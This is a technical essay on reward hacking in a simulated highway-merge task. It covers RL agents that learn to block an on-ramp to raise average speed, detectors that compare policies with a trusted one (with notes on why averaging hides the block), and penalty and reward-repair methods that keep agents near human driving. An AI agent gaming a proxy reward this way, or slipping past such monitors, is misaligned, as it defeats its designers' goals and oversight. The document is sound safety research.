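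The reward that Pan and colleagues tested on the bottleneck was almost certainly the one with too small a penalty for lane changes, though they never say so directly. Their benchmark for detecting bad policies includes a set from the bottleneck with a misweighted reward, and they used only two misweighted traffic rewards, one for acceleration and one for lane changes. Larger networks did worse on the true reward only with the misweighted lane-change reward. The figure labels left in the web version of the paper call one pair of rewards "bottle" and another "accel", and the text reports reward hacking for "bottle" but none for "accel". It would also be odd to test lane changes on a simple merge if a road with four lanes was available.

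The benchmark also has a set of policies trained on the merge with a misweighted reward. By elimination, this should be the acceleration reward, which supposedly caused no harm, yet Pan and colleagues label 7 of the 10 policies problematic. One of the researchers assigned these labels by comparing each policy's true reward with that of the others, so a set can contain many bad policies even if larger networks do no worse than small ones. The bad policies in this set may have been small networks that drove poorly. Consistent with this, the policy they chose as an acceptable example was the largest they used for any traffic reward, with two layers of 96 units. For the speed reward, they chose one with a single layer of four. They may also have run the lane-change reward on both roads, in which case the road for the acceleration reward is unknown.

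Pan and colleagues also don't report how the agent drove through the bottleneck. Since it can't steer, it must have affected lane changes mostly through the human-model drivers. A slow car in one lane makes drivers behind it change lanes, as Cassidy and Rudjanakanoknad filmed on the real highway in San Diego. The larger networks may have learned to hold a controlled car back in one lane, which let cars in the next lane through the narrowing faster and made the cars behind it change lanes. A strong penalty on lane changes would have made this not worth doing. This is a guess, and other strategies would fit the reported result equally well.

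The objective that Pan and colleagues list for all the traffic tasks doesn't include lane changes. But a reward can hardly penalize lane changes too little unless the true reward also penalizes them, so the true reward on the bottleneck presumably had a term for them. That would make it different from the true reward on the merge, so the sizes of the drops on the two roads can't be compared.

### Why the weak acceleration penalty did no harm

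Both misweighted rewards kept the commute time term and reduced the penalty on something else, but only one made larger networks do worse. The simplest explanation is that Pan and colleagues cut one penalty more than the other, and this can't be ruled out without knowing the weights.

A second explanation is that a smaller penalty on acceleration only made the agent drive somewhat harder, while a smaller penalty on lane changes made a different strategy the best one. To see how much the difference could matter, suppose first that cars can shorten their trips by accelerating harder, with no sudden change in what they do. If a is how hard they accelerate, a simple version of the true cost is

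$$\text{cost}=\frac{c}{a}+w\,a$$

where the first term is commute time, w is the true weight on acceleration, and c is smaller for an agent that drives more skilfully. The lowest cost comes at a = √(c/w). An agent trained with only a fraction q of the correct weight accelerates harder, at √(c/(qw)), and its true cost exceeds the minimum by a factor of

$$\frac{1}{2}\left(\sqrt{q}+\frac{1}{\sqrt{q}}\right)$$

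With 90% of the correct weight, the agent does about 0.1% worse than the best possible. With half the weight it does 6% worse, and with a quarter of the weight, 25% worse. These percentages don't depend on c, so a larger network that drives more skilfully lowers the true cost whatever the error in the weight. If it cut c by a quarter, the true cost would fall by 13%. True reward would therefore rise as the networks grew, even though the proxy would be wrong at every size.

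Lane changes could work differently if the agent has two distinct strategies to choose from. Suppose that on the bottleneck it can keep the cars in their lanes, which costs 50 in commute time and 4 lane changes, or make them weave, which costs 40 in commute time and 20 lane changes. The total cost of each then depends on the weight per lane change:

| Weight on each lane change | Keeping lanes | Weaving |
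|---|---|---|
| 1 (the true weight) | 54 | 60 |
| 0.7 | 52.8 | 54 |
| 0.6 | 52.4 | 52 |
| 0.2 | 50.8 | 44 |

Cutting the weight to 0.7 changes nothing, because keeping lanes still scores better than weaving. At any weight below 0.625, weaving scores better, and the true cost rises from 54 to 60. If only the larger networks can find the weaving strategy, true reward stays level as the networks grow and then drops suddenly, which is the pattern Pan and colleagues report.

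On the merge, the car can also block the ramp. Blocking involves less acceleration than merging, so reducing the acceleration penalty makes blocking less attractive. Suppose merging incurs a penalty of 50 for commute time and 10 for acceleration, while blocking incurs 80 and 2. With a weight of 1 on acceleration, the totals are 60 for merging and 82 for blocking. With a weight of 0.5, they are 55 and 81. Blocking would have the lower total only if the weight rose above 3.75. So the dangerous mistake on the merge may be to penalize acceleration too much, which Pan and colleagues didn't test.

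All of these numbers are invented, and the explanation is a conjecture. Pan and colleagues' data fit it but don't confirm it. They found that the proxy and true rewards were highly correlated in the acceleration case, and weren't surprised to see no reward hacking there. But the bottleneck proxy was also positively correlated with its true reward, and the agent still hacked it. If two parts of a true reward varied independently and by equal amounts, halving the weight on either one would leave a correlation of about 0.95 between proxy and true reward, whether that part penalized acceleration or lane changes. Reward hacking depends on whether a strategy exists that does well on the proxy and badly on the true reward.

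Theory gives no guarantee that a small error in the weights is safe. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Gaming* (2022) examines when optimizing a proxy could lead to worse behaviour. According to Laidlaw and colleagues, it concludes that a proxy is unhackable only if it is the true reward multiplied by some constant. The smooth example above shows why this standard is so hard to meet. An agent that moves from the best acceleration toward the one with the highest proxy reward raises its proxy reward and lowers its true reward at every step, so the acceleration reward is hackable by this standard even if the total loss is only 0.1%. Pan and colleagues asked the more practical question of whether true reward falls as the agent gets more capable.

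Across Pan and colleagues' four simulators, rewards with wrong weights did less damage than rewards with a wrong measure. Larger networks did worse with one of the four misweighted rewards, three of the four ontological ones and the single scope one. Nine rewards are too few to establish a rule, and the researchers chose each by hand. Still, the pattern is consistent with the idea that dropping or replacing a quantity in the reward opens up a new strategy more often than changing its weight does.

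Liu and colleagues found something similar when they tried to protect agents against flawed rewards. One of their methods assumes that the designers know which quantities matter and are unsure only of the weights. It did best when the test used the quantities in the proxy, but its performance declined when the test used the quantities in the true reward, which for traffic included commute time instead of speed. The performance of a method that assumed nothing about which quantities mattered declined very little.

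The harmless result for acceleration also covers only one way of making an agent more capable, which is enlarging its network. When Pan and colleagues reduced the penalty for jerky movement in Riverraid, larger networks did no worse on the true reward, but in what appears to be the same task, longer training eventually made the true reward fall. They don't report varying the training time for the acceleration reward, so longer training might have produced a strategy that the larger networks didn't find. Training agents at several penalty weights between zero and the correct one would help explain why acceleration and lane changes gave different results. If the agent only drives harder as the penalty shrinks, the true reward should fall gradually, but if it switches to a new strategy, the true reward should change abruptly at a particular weight.

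## Spotting the blocking policy without seeing the true reward

In the simulator, researchers can catch a blocking policy by computing commute times, which the designers of a real system may not have. Pan and colleagues' Polynomaly task tests whether someone can recognise a bad policy just by comparing it with one that people already trust. A detector receives a trusted policy and an unknown one, and gives the unknown one a higher score the more suspicious it seems, without access to the true reward.

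### The policies and their labels

Pan and colleagues built the test from policies they had already trained. One of the researchers labelled each policy acceptable or problematic based on its true reward, and they left out the ambiguous ones. The set for the average-speed reward has 23 policies, 7 of them problematic. Each run lasts 270 steps. The trusted policy is a network with only four hidden units.

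Leaving out the ambiguous policies makes the task easier than it would be in practice, where a designer would have to judge them too. A policy that blocked the ramp for a minute and then merged might well have been left out. The labels are also based only on the true reward, not on what the car did. Most of the seven problematic policies probably block the ramp, since blocking caused the drop in true reward on this task, but a policy that merged badly enough could have received the same label.

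### How the detectors compare two policies

The detectors compare the probability distributions from which the two policies draw their accelerations, as follows:

1. The unknown policy drives the controlled cars for a whole run.
2. Every 10 steps, the detector gives the trusted policy the same inputs and records what distribution it would have used.
3. It measures the distance between the two distributions, which gives 27 distances over 270 steps.
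4. It reduces them to one score, either their mean or their range (the largest minus the smallest).

The trusted policy never drives during the test. It only responds to situations that the unknown policy creates, some of which may never have occurred in the trusted policy's training.

Pan and colleagues used two measures of distance. Both are easiest to define when there are only a few possible actions, with probabilities pᵢ under one policy and qᵢ under the other. The Jensen-Shannon divergence builds on the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence:

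$$\text{KL}(P\,\|\,Q)=\sum_i p_i\log_2\frac{p_i}{q_i},\qquad \text{JS}(P,Q)=\tfrac12\text{KL}(P\,\|\,M)+\tfrac12\text{KL}(Q\,\|\,M)$$

Here M is the average of the two distributions. The Hellinger distance is

$$H(P,Q)=\sqrt{1-\sum_i\sqrt{p_i\,q_i}}$$

The Jensen-Shannon divergence and the Hellinger distance are both 0 when the policies behave identically and 1 when they have no action in common. Suppose that in one situation the trusted policy brakes with probability 10%, holds its speed with 20% and accelerates with 70%, while the unknown policy brakes with 70%, holds with 20% and accelerates with 10%. Their average M is then 40%, 20% and 40%, the Jensen-Shannon divergence is 0.37 and the Hellinger distance is 0.52. For a continuous acceleration, integrals replace the sums.

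### The scores

Pan and colleagues scored the detectors by AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. This is the chance that a randomly chosen bad policy gets a higher score than a randomly chosen good one, with ties counting as half. For example, if three bad policies score 0.9, 0.6 and 0.3 and two good ones score 0.5 and 0.4, the bad policy scores higher in four of the six possible pairs, so the AUROC is 67%. A perfect detector gets 100%, and one that guesses at random gets about 50%.

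| Set of policies | Mean Jensen-Shannon | Mean Hellinger | Range of Hellinger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Merge, average speed | 52.7% | 55.4% | 71.4% |
| Merge, speed near the merge only | 74.6% | 74.6% | 57.1% |
| Merge, wrong weights | 81.0% | 81.0% | 76.2% |
| Bottleneck, wrong weights | 88.9% | 88.9% | 74.1% |

Both mean-distance detectors did worst on the set with the blocking policies. That set has 7 bad policies and 16 good ones, which makes 112 pairs of one bad and one good policy. The mean Jensen-Shannon detector ranked 59 of these pairs correctly, the mean Hellinger detector 62, and the range detector 80, compared with the 56 expected from guessing. Each detector scored below 60% on at least one of the four sets, so none was reliable across all of them.

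The low scores of the two mean-distance detectors imply that many harmless policies differed from the trusted policy about as much as the harmful ones did. This isn't surprising when the trusted policy is a network of four units. A larger network that merges more smoothly will also choose different accelerations, and the detectors count any difference as suspicious, whether it makes traffic better or worse.

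### Why averaging may hide a stopped car

A car that blocks the ramp has to act unusually only briefly, when it brakes where the trusted policy would have kept going. After that, it has to stay still. If the two policies' outputs are fairly similar once the car has stopped, most of the 27 distances will be small and the mean will hide the few large ones.

This could easily happen, because the trusted policy may never have controlled a car stopped at the front of a blocked ramp in training, so its output there is close to arbitrary. The car's speed also can't fall below zero, so a wide range of outputs would keep it stopped.

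In an invented example, both policies draw accelerations from bell curves with the same spread. The blocking policy's average differs from the trusted policy's by one spread at 24 of the comparisons and by ten spreads at the 3 made while it is braking. A harmless policy with a slightly different driving style differs by two spreads every time:

| Score | Blocking policy | Harmless policy |
|---|---|---|
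| Mean Hellinger distance | 0.42 | 0.63 |
| Range of Hellinger distances | 0.66 | 0 |
| Mean KL divergence | 8.7 | 2.9 |

The mean Hellinger distance ranks the harmless policy as more suspicious than the blocking policy. Each distance is at most 1, so three extreme disagreements add less to the mean than 24 mild ones. The mean Jensen-Shannon detector would make the same mistake. The range and the mean KL divergence both rank the policies correctly. KL divergence has no upper limit and here grows with the square of the difference.

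If the trusted policy would always have pulled away from the front of the queue, the distance would stay large for as long as the car was parked. The range measures only how much the distance varies, so it could miss this case. A similar effect may explain why the range did worse than the means on the set trained on speed near the merge, though this is a guess.

Small differences in a car's actions at each step can add up to a blocked ramp. Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024) prove in *Preventing Reward Hacking with Occupancy Measure Regularization*, the first version of *Correlated Proxies*, that two policies can choose almost the same actions on average and still differ by nearly the full possible range of true reward. Their proof uses a toy problem with two situations, in which the agent earns nothing until it takes the action that moves it from one to the other.

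The same reasoning applies to a car waiting on the ramp. Suppose the trusted policy has a 5% chance of moving off at each step, so that it waits 20 steps on average, and the unknown policy never moves off. The Hellinger distance is only 0.16 and the Jensen-Shannon divergence 0.03 at every step, so the range of each would be zero. But after 270 steps the trusted car has about a one in a million chance of still waiting, while the unknown car is certain to be there. The real policies choose an acceleration instead of deciding whether to go, but a slight shift toward braking could have much the same effect.

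Laidlaw and colleagues also show that distance from the trusted policy can raise false alarms, since the best possible policy in the same toy problem can be arbitrarily far from the trusted one. In their more concrete example, a simulated robot should water tomatoes but also earns proxy reward for standing at a sprinkler. Measured by choice of actions, the policy that exploits the sprinkler is closer to the trusted policy than the one that waters the most tomatoes.

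### How much 23 policies can establish

The scores for the average-speed set are very uncertain. A detector that assigned scores at random would reach 71.4% or better about 6% of the time, and at least one of several such detectors would do so more often. By a standard approximation, the 95% confidence interval for AUROC is roughly 47% to 96% for the range detector and 26% to 79% for the mean Jensen-Shannon detector. The test therefore doesn't show that the range detector beats chance or that the mean Jensen-Shannon detector is useless.

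Each of the seven bad policies accounts for a seventh of the pairs, so moving one from the bottom of the ranking to the top would raise the AUROC by 14 points, almost as much as the range detector's 16-point lead over the mean Hellinger detector. The merge set with the wrong weights has 7 bad policies out of 10, which gives only 21 pairs, each worth almost 5 points.

Reducing the standard error of the range detector's score from about 12 points to 5 would take around 150 policies with the same share of bad ones, which is mostly a matter of computer time. It would be more useful to train them from different random starts at each network size, so that a detector couldn't succeed just by recognising large networks.

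AUROC also doesn't depend on how high a score counts as an alarm, but anyone using a detector has to choose that threshold. In *RH-Detect* (2026), a benchmark of detectors for reward hacking by language models, the weakest detector, GPT-5 Nano, had an AUROC of 82%, higher than any detector's on the average-speed set. Yet at the benchmark's common threshold, it raised a false alarm on 35% of the harmless cases. At that rate, a detector would reject about 6 of the 16 acceptable merge policies.

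### A later detector on the same road

Laidlaw and colleagues tested another kind of detector on the merge, one that considers the traffic situations a policy leads to as well as the actions it chooses. It uses the policy's occupancy measure, which records how often each combination of situation and action occurs, with later steps discounted. In the waiting example, a car parked on the ramp hardly changes the average choice of action, but it greatly changes the occupancy measure because the simulation spends most of its time in a situation that the trusted policy quickly leaves.

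This comparison comes with a guarantee. A policy's return is the sum over all situations and actions of the reward for each, weighted by its occupancy. So if every reward lies between 0 and 1,

$$|J(\pi_{\text{trusted}})-J(\pi)|\;\le\;\sum_{s,a}\left|\mu_{\text{trusted}}(s,a)-\mu_{\pi}(s,a)\right|$$

where J is the return and μ(s, a) is the occupancy of action a in situation s. The bound holds for any such reward, including a true reward that nobody has written down. If the sum is 0.05, the unknown policy can't lose more than 0.05 of true reward. A large sum proves nothing, though, since a policy can visit very different situations and do better in them. The guarantee can therefore clear a policy but can't show that one is harmful.

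There are too many possible traffic situations to list, so Laidlaw and colleagues estimate the difference by training a second network, called a discriminator, to tell samples from the two policies apart. When the discriminator is trained well, its output for a sample approaches the logarithm of how many times more common that sample is under the unknown policy than under the other. Averaging this output over the unknown policy's own driving gives an estimate of the KL divergence between the two occupancy measures.

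Laidlaw and colleagues used their own training runs rather than the 23 Polynomaly policies. They cut each run into ten segments and tested how well distance from a trusted policy, here imitated human driving, identified the segments with reward hacking. On the merge, the detector based on occupancy measures had an AUROC of 1.00, and the one based on the KL divergence between action distributions had 0.98. This difference gives little reason to prefer either detector on the merge, although Laidlaw and colleagues found that occupancy measures detect hacking better overall.

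This result differs sharply from Pan and colleagues' 52.7%, even though both tests include detectors that average the distance between action distributions. KL divergence may explain some of the gap, as in the invented example above, but the choice of trusted policy is probably more important. Laidlaw and colleagues began training from the trusted policy itself, so every difference from it developed during that run, whereas Pan and colleagues compared networks of different sizes with a trusted four-unit network.

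Starting training from the trusted policy also makes the test easier. Training presumably moved each policy further from human driving and closer to blocking at the same time, so a detector that only counted training rounds might have done well too.

*RH-Detect* warns of a related problem when a benchmark pools examples from several sources. Suppose one source has nine bad examples and one good one, and another has one bad and nine good. A detector that scores everything from the first source higher, and guesses within each source, gets a pooled AUROC of 90%, although it is no better than chance on either source alone. *RH-Detect* therefore also reports the average AUROC per source. Early and late training segments could act like the two sources, so a similar test for Laidlaw and colleagues' detector could be to separate blocking from merging policies that had trained for the same number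 of rounds.

The comparison should also include policies trained directly on commute time. These improve on imitated human driving and presumably also differ from it, so a detector that measures only that difference could flag them along with the policies that block the ramp.

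## Keeping the agent close to human driving

Designers can use the distance between an agent's driving and human driving during training as well as afterwards. If they subtract it from the reward, the agent earns less the more its driving differs from a person's. Pan and colleagues suggested building a detector into the training objective, but warned that the agent would then be optimising against it. Laidlaw and colleagues tried such a penalty on the merge. With a penalty of the right size, the agent kept merging and shortened commutes compared with human driving, but they found that size by looking at the true reward.

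### What counts as a proxy

Laidlaw and colleagues call average speed a proxy for commute time if the two rewards are positively correlated under the base policy, here imitated human driving. Reward hacking then means ending up with less true reward than that policy earns. The correlation is

$$r=\text{average of}\left[\frac{\tilde R-\tilde m}{\tilde\sigma}\times\frac{R-m}{\sigma}\right]$$

R̃ is the proxy reward at one moment of driving, and R is the true reward at the same moment. Under the base policy, their averages are m̃ and m, and their standard deviations are σ̃ and σ.

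Any positive correlation satisfies the definition, however weak. It also allows the two rewards to disagree by any amount in situations that human drivers rarely encounter, such as sitting stopped at the front of an open ramp for minutes.

### Why two studies found opposite correlations

Laidlaw and colleagues found a positive correlation between the average-speed reward and the true reward, while Pan and colleagues found a negative one on the same road. The two groups measured different drivers and used different units.

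Pan and colleagues computed the correlation between the proxy and true rewards from 30 runs of each of two snapshots per network, one from the first 1% of training and one from when the network earned the most proxy reward. Neither snapshot drives like a person, because the early one's weights are still close to their random starting values and the later one, if the network is large, blocks the ramp. Laidlaw and colleagues instead compared the two rewards at individual moments while the controlled cars imitated human drivers.

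Some invented figures show how this can reverse the sign:

| Situation | Average speed (m/s) | Average time since entering (s) |
|---|---|---|
| Human driving, light traffic | 20 | 25 |
| Human driving, heavy traffic | 12 | 42 |
| Agent blocks the ramp late in the run | 21 | 40 |
| Agent blocks the ramp early in the run | 23 | 90 |

Traffic varies mainly in congestion when people drive, but mainly in how long the block has lasted when the agent blocks the ramp. A longer block means faster highway traffic and a longer wait on the ramp.

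The choice of policy probably matters more than the unit. Laidlaw and colleagues also compared the rewards at individual moments under the policy trained on average speed, and the correlation still broke down. The acceleration term in the 2022 true reward is unlikely to explain the negative sign, because blocking reduces braking, which should bring the two rewards closer together.

So the two results are compatible. A correlation measured on human traffic is only informative about traffic that resembles it.

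### A lower bound on the true reward

This suggests letting the agent pursue the proxy only where human drivers also go. Laidlaw and colleagues prove a bound that shows how far it can safely stray:

$$\frac{J(\pi,R)-J(\pi_{\text{base}},R)}{\sigma}\;\ge\;\frac{1}{r}\left(\frac{J(\pi,\tilde R)-J(\pi_{\text{base}},\tilde R)}{\tilde\sigma}-\sqrt{(1-r^2)\,\chi^2}\right)$$

J is the discounted return, as before. The left side is the agent's improvement over human driving in true reward, measured in standard deviations. The first term in the bracket is its improvement in proxy reward, which designers can measure directly. The last term is a deduction for driving differently. It depends on χ², the chi-squared divergence between the two occupancy measures:

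$$\chi^2=\text{average over the agent's driving of}\left[\frac{\mu_\pi(s,a)}{\mu_{\text{base}}(s,a)}-1\right]$$

The fraction is how many times more often the agent takes action a in situation s than the base policy does.

The proof splits the standardised proxy reward into r times the standardised true reward and a remainder. Under the base policy, the remainder has mean zero and standard deviation √(1 − r²). An agent can raise its proxy reward without raising its true reward by seeking out moments where the remainder is high. But a change in driving can raise the average of any quantity by at most its standard deviation times √χ². The bound therefore takes the standardised proxy reward, subtracts the most that the remainder could have contributed, and divides by r to convert the rest into true reward.

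Suppose r is 0.8, so that √(1 − r²) is 0.6. An agent that gains 0.4 standard deviations of proxy reward with √χ² at 0.5 must have gained at least (0.4 − 0.3)/0.8, or about 0.13 standard deviations of true reward. An agent that gains 2 standard deviations of proxy reward with √χ² at 5 could have lost as much as 1.25 standard deviations of true reward.

Blocking the ramp makes χ² very large. Suppose human-like driving spends 0.1% of its time stopped at the front of an open ramp, and a blocking policy spends 90%. If all other situations are grouped into one, √χ² is about 28 for the blocking policy. For a policy that spends 2% of its time there, √χ² is only 0.6, so the bound allows a short pause but not a permanent block. If the base policy never visits a situation, the ratio is infinite and the bound gives no guarantee for an agent that visits it.

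A worse proxy doesn't give a better guarantee, despite the factor 1/r, because the proxy gain can't exceed √χ². For a √χ² of 0.5, the bound can guarantee at most 0.25 standard deviations when r is 0.8, and 0.08 when r is 0.3.

The bound also does not guarantee that improvement is possible. Laidlaw and colleagues construct problems in which some policy beats the base policy on both rewards, but the bound is zero or less for every policy. In such cases, the safest choice under the bound is to keep driving like a person.

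### Training with the penalty

Dropping the constants from the bound leaves the quantity to maximise:

$$J(\pi,\tilde R)-\lambda\sqrt{\chi^2},\qquad \lambda=\tilde\sigma\sqrt{1-r^2}$$

The number λ is the strength of the penalty. Laidlaw and colleagues call their training method ORPO, for occupancy-regularized policy optimization. Each round has five steps:

1. The current policy drives for a number of runs, and the base policy drives for the same number.
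2. A discriminator, like the one in their detection test, trains on the two sets of driving. Its output d(s, a) estimates the logarithm of the ratio in the formula for χ².
3. The average of e^d − 1 over the agent's driving gives an estimate of χ².
4. Each reward changes from R̃ to R̃ − (λ/√χ²)(e^d − 1).
5. PPO updates the policy with the changed rewards.

A moment that is equally common in both kinds of driving has d = 0 and keeps its reward. A moment 900 times as common under the agent loses 899λ/√χ², and one that is rarer under the agent than in human driving gains a little. The agent therefore loses reward at every step that its car stands at the front of the ramp. PPO credits actions with the rewards that follow them, so these losses also count against the braking that brought the car there.

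The exponential can become very large when the discriminator is very confident. To keep training stable, Laidlaw and colleagues cap the discriminator's adjustment and discard the most extreme 1% of values at each end when they estimate χ². The cap departs from the theory, but its size mattered little. Making it ten times larger or smaller changed the median true reward on the merge from −1.15 thousand to −1.24 thousand or −1.18 thousand.

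### Results on the merge

Laidlaw and colleagues compared penalties on three kinds of difference: in the choice of actions, in how often each situation occurs, and in how often each situation and action occur together. They measured each with χ² and with KL divergence, and trained five runs at every strength. The table gives the median true reward at whichever strength did best:

| Policy | True reward (thousands) | Standard deviation |
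|---|---|---|
| Imitated human driving | −2.28 | 0.00 |
| Average speed, no penalty | −57.38 | 3.53 |
| Penalty on actions, χ² | −1.29 | 0.10 |
| Penalty on actions, KL | −1.33 | 0.05 |
| Penalty on situations, χ² | −2.18 | 0.38 |
| Penalty on situations, KL | −1.34 | 22.6 |
| Penalty on situations and actions, χ² | −1.15 | 0.05 |
| Penalty on situations and actions, KL | −1.25 | 0.06 |
| Trained on the true reward | −0.93 | 0.11 |

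The best occupancy penalty achieved 84% of the improvement over human driving that came from training on commute time, and the best action penalty achieved 73%. The flawed reward was therefore still useful, since the agent learned to improve traffic from average speed alone once the penalty discouraged blocking. The gap between the two penalties is small, at 0.14 thousand, and it is somewhat uncertain because the same runs were used both to pick the best strength and to report its score.

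The median result for the KL penalty on situations looks good, but one run may have failed, because the standard deviation of 22.6 is about what one blocked ramp in five runs would produce. A designer who deployed a single run at that setting would apparently have had a one in five chance of getting the blocking policy.

### How sharply the result depends on strength

The choice of strength mattered far more than the choice of penalty. These are the median scores for χ² penalties, in thousands:

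| Strength λ | Penalty on actions | Penalty on situations and actions |
|---|---|---|
| 0.00001 | −60.43 | −54.35 |
| 0.00002 | −62.01 | −1.35 |
| 0.00004 | −50.84 | −1.15 |
| 0.0001 | −1.29 | −1.38 |
| 0.0002 | −1.70 | −1.85 |

Raising the strength of the action penalty from 0.00004 to 0.0001 moved the score from about 22 times worse than the human score to well above it. For the occupancy penalty, the change came at a strength of 0.00002. The standard deviation there was 30.28, which is consistent with the car blocking the on-ramp in two runs and merging in three.

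If blocking and merging are two separate strategies, we would expect a sudden change. The penalty lowers the value of blocking until merging is worth more, and then the agent switches. Beyond that point, a stronger penalty only pulls the agent's driving back toward the human model, so the score falls gradually toward −2.28. With the KL penalty on actions, the agent scored better than human driving at every strength from 0.00025 to 0.01, a forty-fold range.

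The threshold is specific to this set-up, in which Laidlaw and colleagues had tuned the training so that reward hacking would occur when there was no penalty. A different learning rate or longer training might make the agent pursue average speed harder, and a strength of 0.0001 might then be too weak. They also started training from a policy that imitated human driving, which probably made it easier for the penalty to keep the agent close to human driving. Their experiment doesn't show whether the same strengths would bring an agent back to human-like driving after it had learned to block the on-ramp.

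### Choosing the strength without the true reward

Liu and colleagues object that designers can't select the strength by true reward in practice, because the true reward is assumed to be unknown. A designer who had commute times for every training run could train on them directly.

The formula for λ gives a starting point. It uses σ̃, the standard deviation of the proxy reward under human driving, which is easy to measure and was 0.0002 on the merge. It also uses r, which designers could estimate from commute times by following a modest number of ordinary trips from start to finish. They would need these times only for human traffic, not for every policy they train.

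On the merge, the best strength for the occupancy penalty was 0.00004, a fifth of σ̃, which is what the formula gives for an r of about 0.98. A strength of 0.0001 corresponds to an r of about 0.87. A designer who knew only that r was positive could choose the most cautious strength, λ = σ̃ = 0.0002. At that strength, the occupancy penalty scored −1.85, still 19% better than human driving.

However, the theory doesn't explain that last score. At λ = σ̃, the penalty is always at least as large as the gain in proxy reward, so an exact method would give the agent no reason to stop driving like the human model. Since the agent did move away and improve, the penalty in the experiment was probably weaker than in the formula. Liu and colleagues found a likely cause, which is that the original ORPO trains its discriminator for only a few steps per round. It therefore underestimates how unusual the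 agent's driving is, and the trained policy still enters situations that human driving rarely or never reaches. Training the discriminator for longer reduced this considerably.

Compared with the best setting, a penalty that is too strong lowers true reward by about 1.1 thousand, because the agent drives roughly like a person, while one that is too weak lowers it by about 56 thousand. Designers who can't tell which side of the threshold they are on should therefore choose a strong penalty and accept a smaller improvement.

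Researchers could also choose the strength of the penalty for departing from human driving by watching the cars, without needing commute times. If they started with a strong penalty and weakened it step by step, they would see the controlled car merge at one setting and park at another. This works on the merge because a parked car is easy to recognise, but it would work less well for a failure that nobody had thought to look for.

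### Training against the worst plausible reward

Liu and colleagues replace the single proxy with every reward that has correlation r with it under human driving. Their agent tries to do as well as possible on whichever of these rewards is worst for it. If R̃ is now standardised, the worst case works out as

$$r\,J(\pi,\tilde R)-\sqrt{1-r^2}\,\sqrt{\chi^2-J(\pi,\tilde R)^2}$$

This is a lower bound on the improvement in standardised true reward, like the one behind ORPO, but tighter. In the earlier example, where r is 0.8, the proxy gain is 0.4 and √χ² is 0.5, it guarantees an improvement of 0.14 standard deviations, compared with 0.125 for the ORPO bound.

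Liu and colleagues choose r by training at several values and keeping the one whose policy has the best worst-case return, which doesn't require knowing the true reward. For the merge, this gave r = 0.3. Dividing the formula by r gives the penalty a weight of 3.2 relative to the proxy reward, while the equivalent weight in ORPO's formula never exceeds 1. The term subtracted inside the root offsets some of this difference. The procedure is still partly circular because the worst case depends on the assumed r, and they acknowledge that it is unclear which worst-case reward is meaningful when the real correlation is unknown.

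To test the policies on traffic, they drew 1,000 sets of weights for the quantities in the true reward, including commute time, at each of several correlation levels. Their method had the highest average score and the lowest variance over a wide range of correlations, while the policy that imitated human driving had the lowest average. ORPO with more discriminator training beat the original version when the correlation was around 0.7 or 0.9.

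The paper describes its policies as only competitive with the alternatives on the true reward, so their advantage lies in protection against other rewards that might have been the true one. That protection has a gap, because the worst-case return leaves out runs in which a policy enters situations that the base policy never visits. The paper reports separately how much time the policy spends in those situations. A car parked at the front of an open ramp could easily be one of them, so a good worst-case return should be read together with that time.

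### Why a penalty on actions was enough here

The action penalty kept the ramp open, although Pan and colleagues' two detectors that averaged action differences did little better than chance at identifying bad policies trained on average speed. One reason is that the two methods compared the agent with different networks. Laidlaw and colleagues used a network that imitates the human-driving formula, under which a stationary car with open road ahead accelerates at close to 1 m/s². If the imitation is accurate in that situation, a parked car's action differs from the network's at every step, so the penalty accumulates for as long as the car blocks the ramp. The detectors used a four-unit trusted network, which may not have favored accelerating as clearly.

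Preventing blocking with a penalty is also easier than detecting it. A harmless policy with an unusual driving style spoils a detector's ranking, but a penalty can reduce that policy's reward too and still work, as long as it subtracts more reward for blocking than the agent gains by blocking. This sacrifices some improvement, as in the fall from −1.29 to −1.70 when the strength of the action penalty doubled. The comparison also favors penalties because researchers tried many strengths and kept the best, but tested each detector only once.

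This is not guaranteed to carry over to other tasks. Laidlaw and colleagues prove that for any penalty on action differences of a very general form, there is some problem in which a policy scores better than the base policy after the penalty but earns less true reward. In their example, with a discount of 0.99, the base policy has a 1% chance of leaving a good situation at each step, and the other policy has a 2% chance. The two policies choose the same action almost every time, but the small difference is repeated over many steps, so the second policy spends a third less of its discounted time in the good situation.

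The merge could have had the same problem if the base policy had been more hesitant, with only a small chance of moving off the ramp at each step. An action penalty of the same strength might then have failed to keep the ramp open.

### Correcting the reward from comparisons

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues change the reward, whereas a penalty leaves the flawed reward in place and limits how far the agent can pursue it. Their method, Preference-Based Reward Repair (PBRR), adds a learned correction g to the proxy reward. They train a policy on the current reward, pair its runs with runs from a reference policy, and ask which run in each pair is better. They then fit g to the answers, retrain and repeat. On the merge, the proxy is average speed and the reference policy imitates a few human driving demonstrations.

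The method models the judge's choice between runs 1 and 2 as a probability that depends on their repaired scores S₁ and S₂:

$$P(\text{run 1 preferred})=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(S_1-S_2)}}$$

If average speed gives a run with a blocked ramp a score of 24 and a human-like run a score of 20, the formula gives the human-like run a 2% chance of being preferred. If the judge prefers it anyway, the reward is wrong somewhere. Subtracting 8 from the blocked run's score or adding 8 to the human-like run's score would raise that chance to 98%. PBRR favours the subtraction by penalising changes to the reward of the preferred run. It also penalises changes when the proxy already ranked a pair correctly. Without these two penalties, the repaired reward was too high for the reference policy's poorer actions, and training was less stable.

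PBRR learned to outperform the reference policy on the merge, but its advantage over the other methods was weaker there than on any other task. After two reward updates, it only matched a method that learns the whole reward from comparisons and doesn't use average speed. The merge was also the only task on which PBRR never had a statistically significant lead over every alternative during training. However, the other methods' performance fluctuated more as comparisons accumulated. Each method had three runs.

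The comparisons on the merge seem to have been fairly easy to learn from. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues tested rival repair methods that fitted the correction the way PBRR does but chose which runs to compare differently. These methods matched PBRR's efficiency only on this task. A blocked ramp changes commute time so much that many different pairs of runs would reveal it.

Another experiment tested whether longer training would expose a new flaw in the repaired reward. On the merge, the true reward stayed the same or improved, which is encouraging because training for longer can bring out an exploit.

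The judge in the experiments was a program that chose between runs according to the true reward, with some randomness. This makes the experiments practical to run, but the program's answers also gave the training information about commute times. Human judges would have to compare whole runs of 300 steps and notice the queue on the ramp. If they watched only the highway, they would probably prefer the blocked run, and the correction would not remove the incentive to block the ramp.
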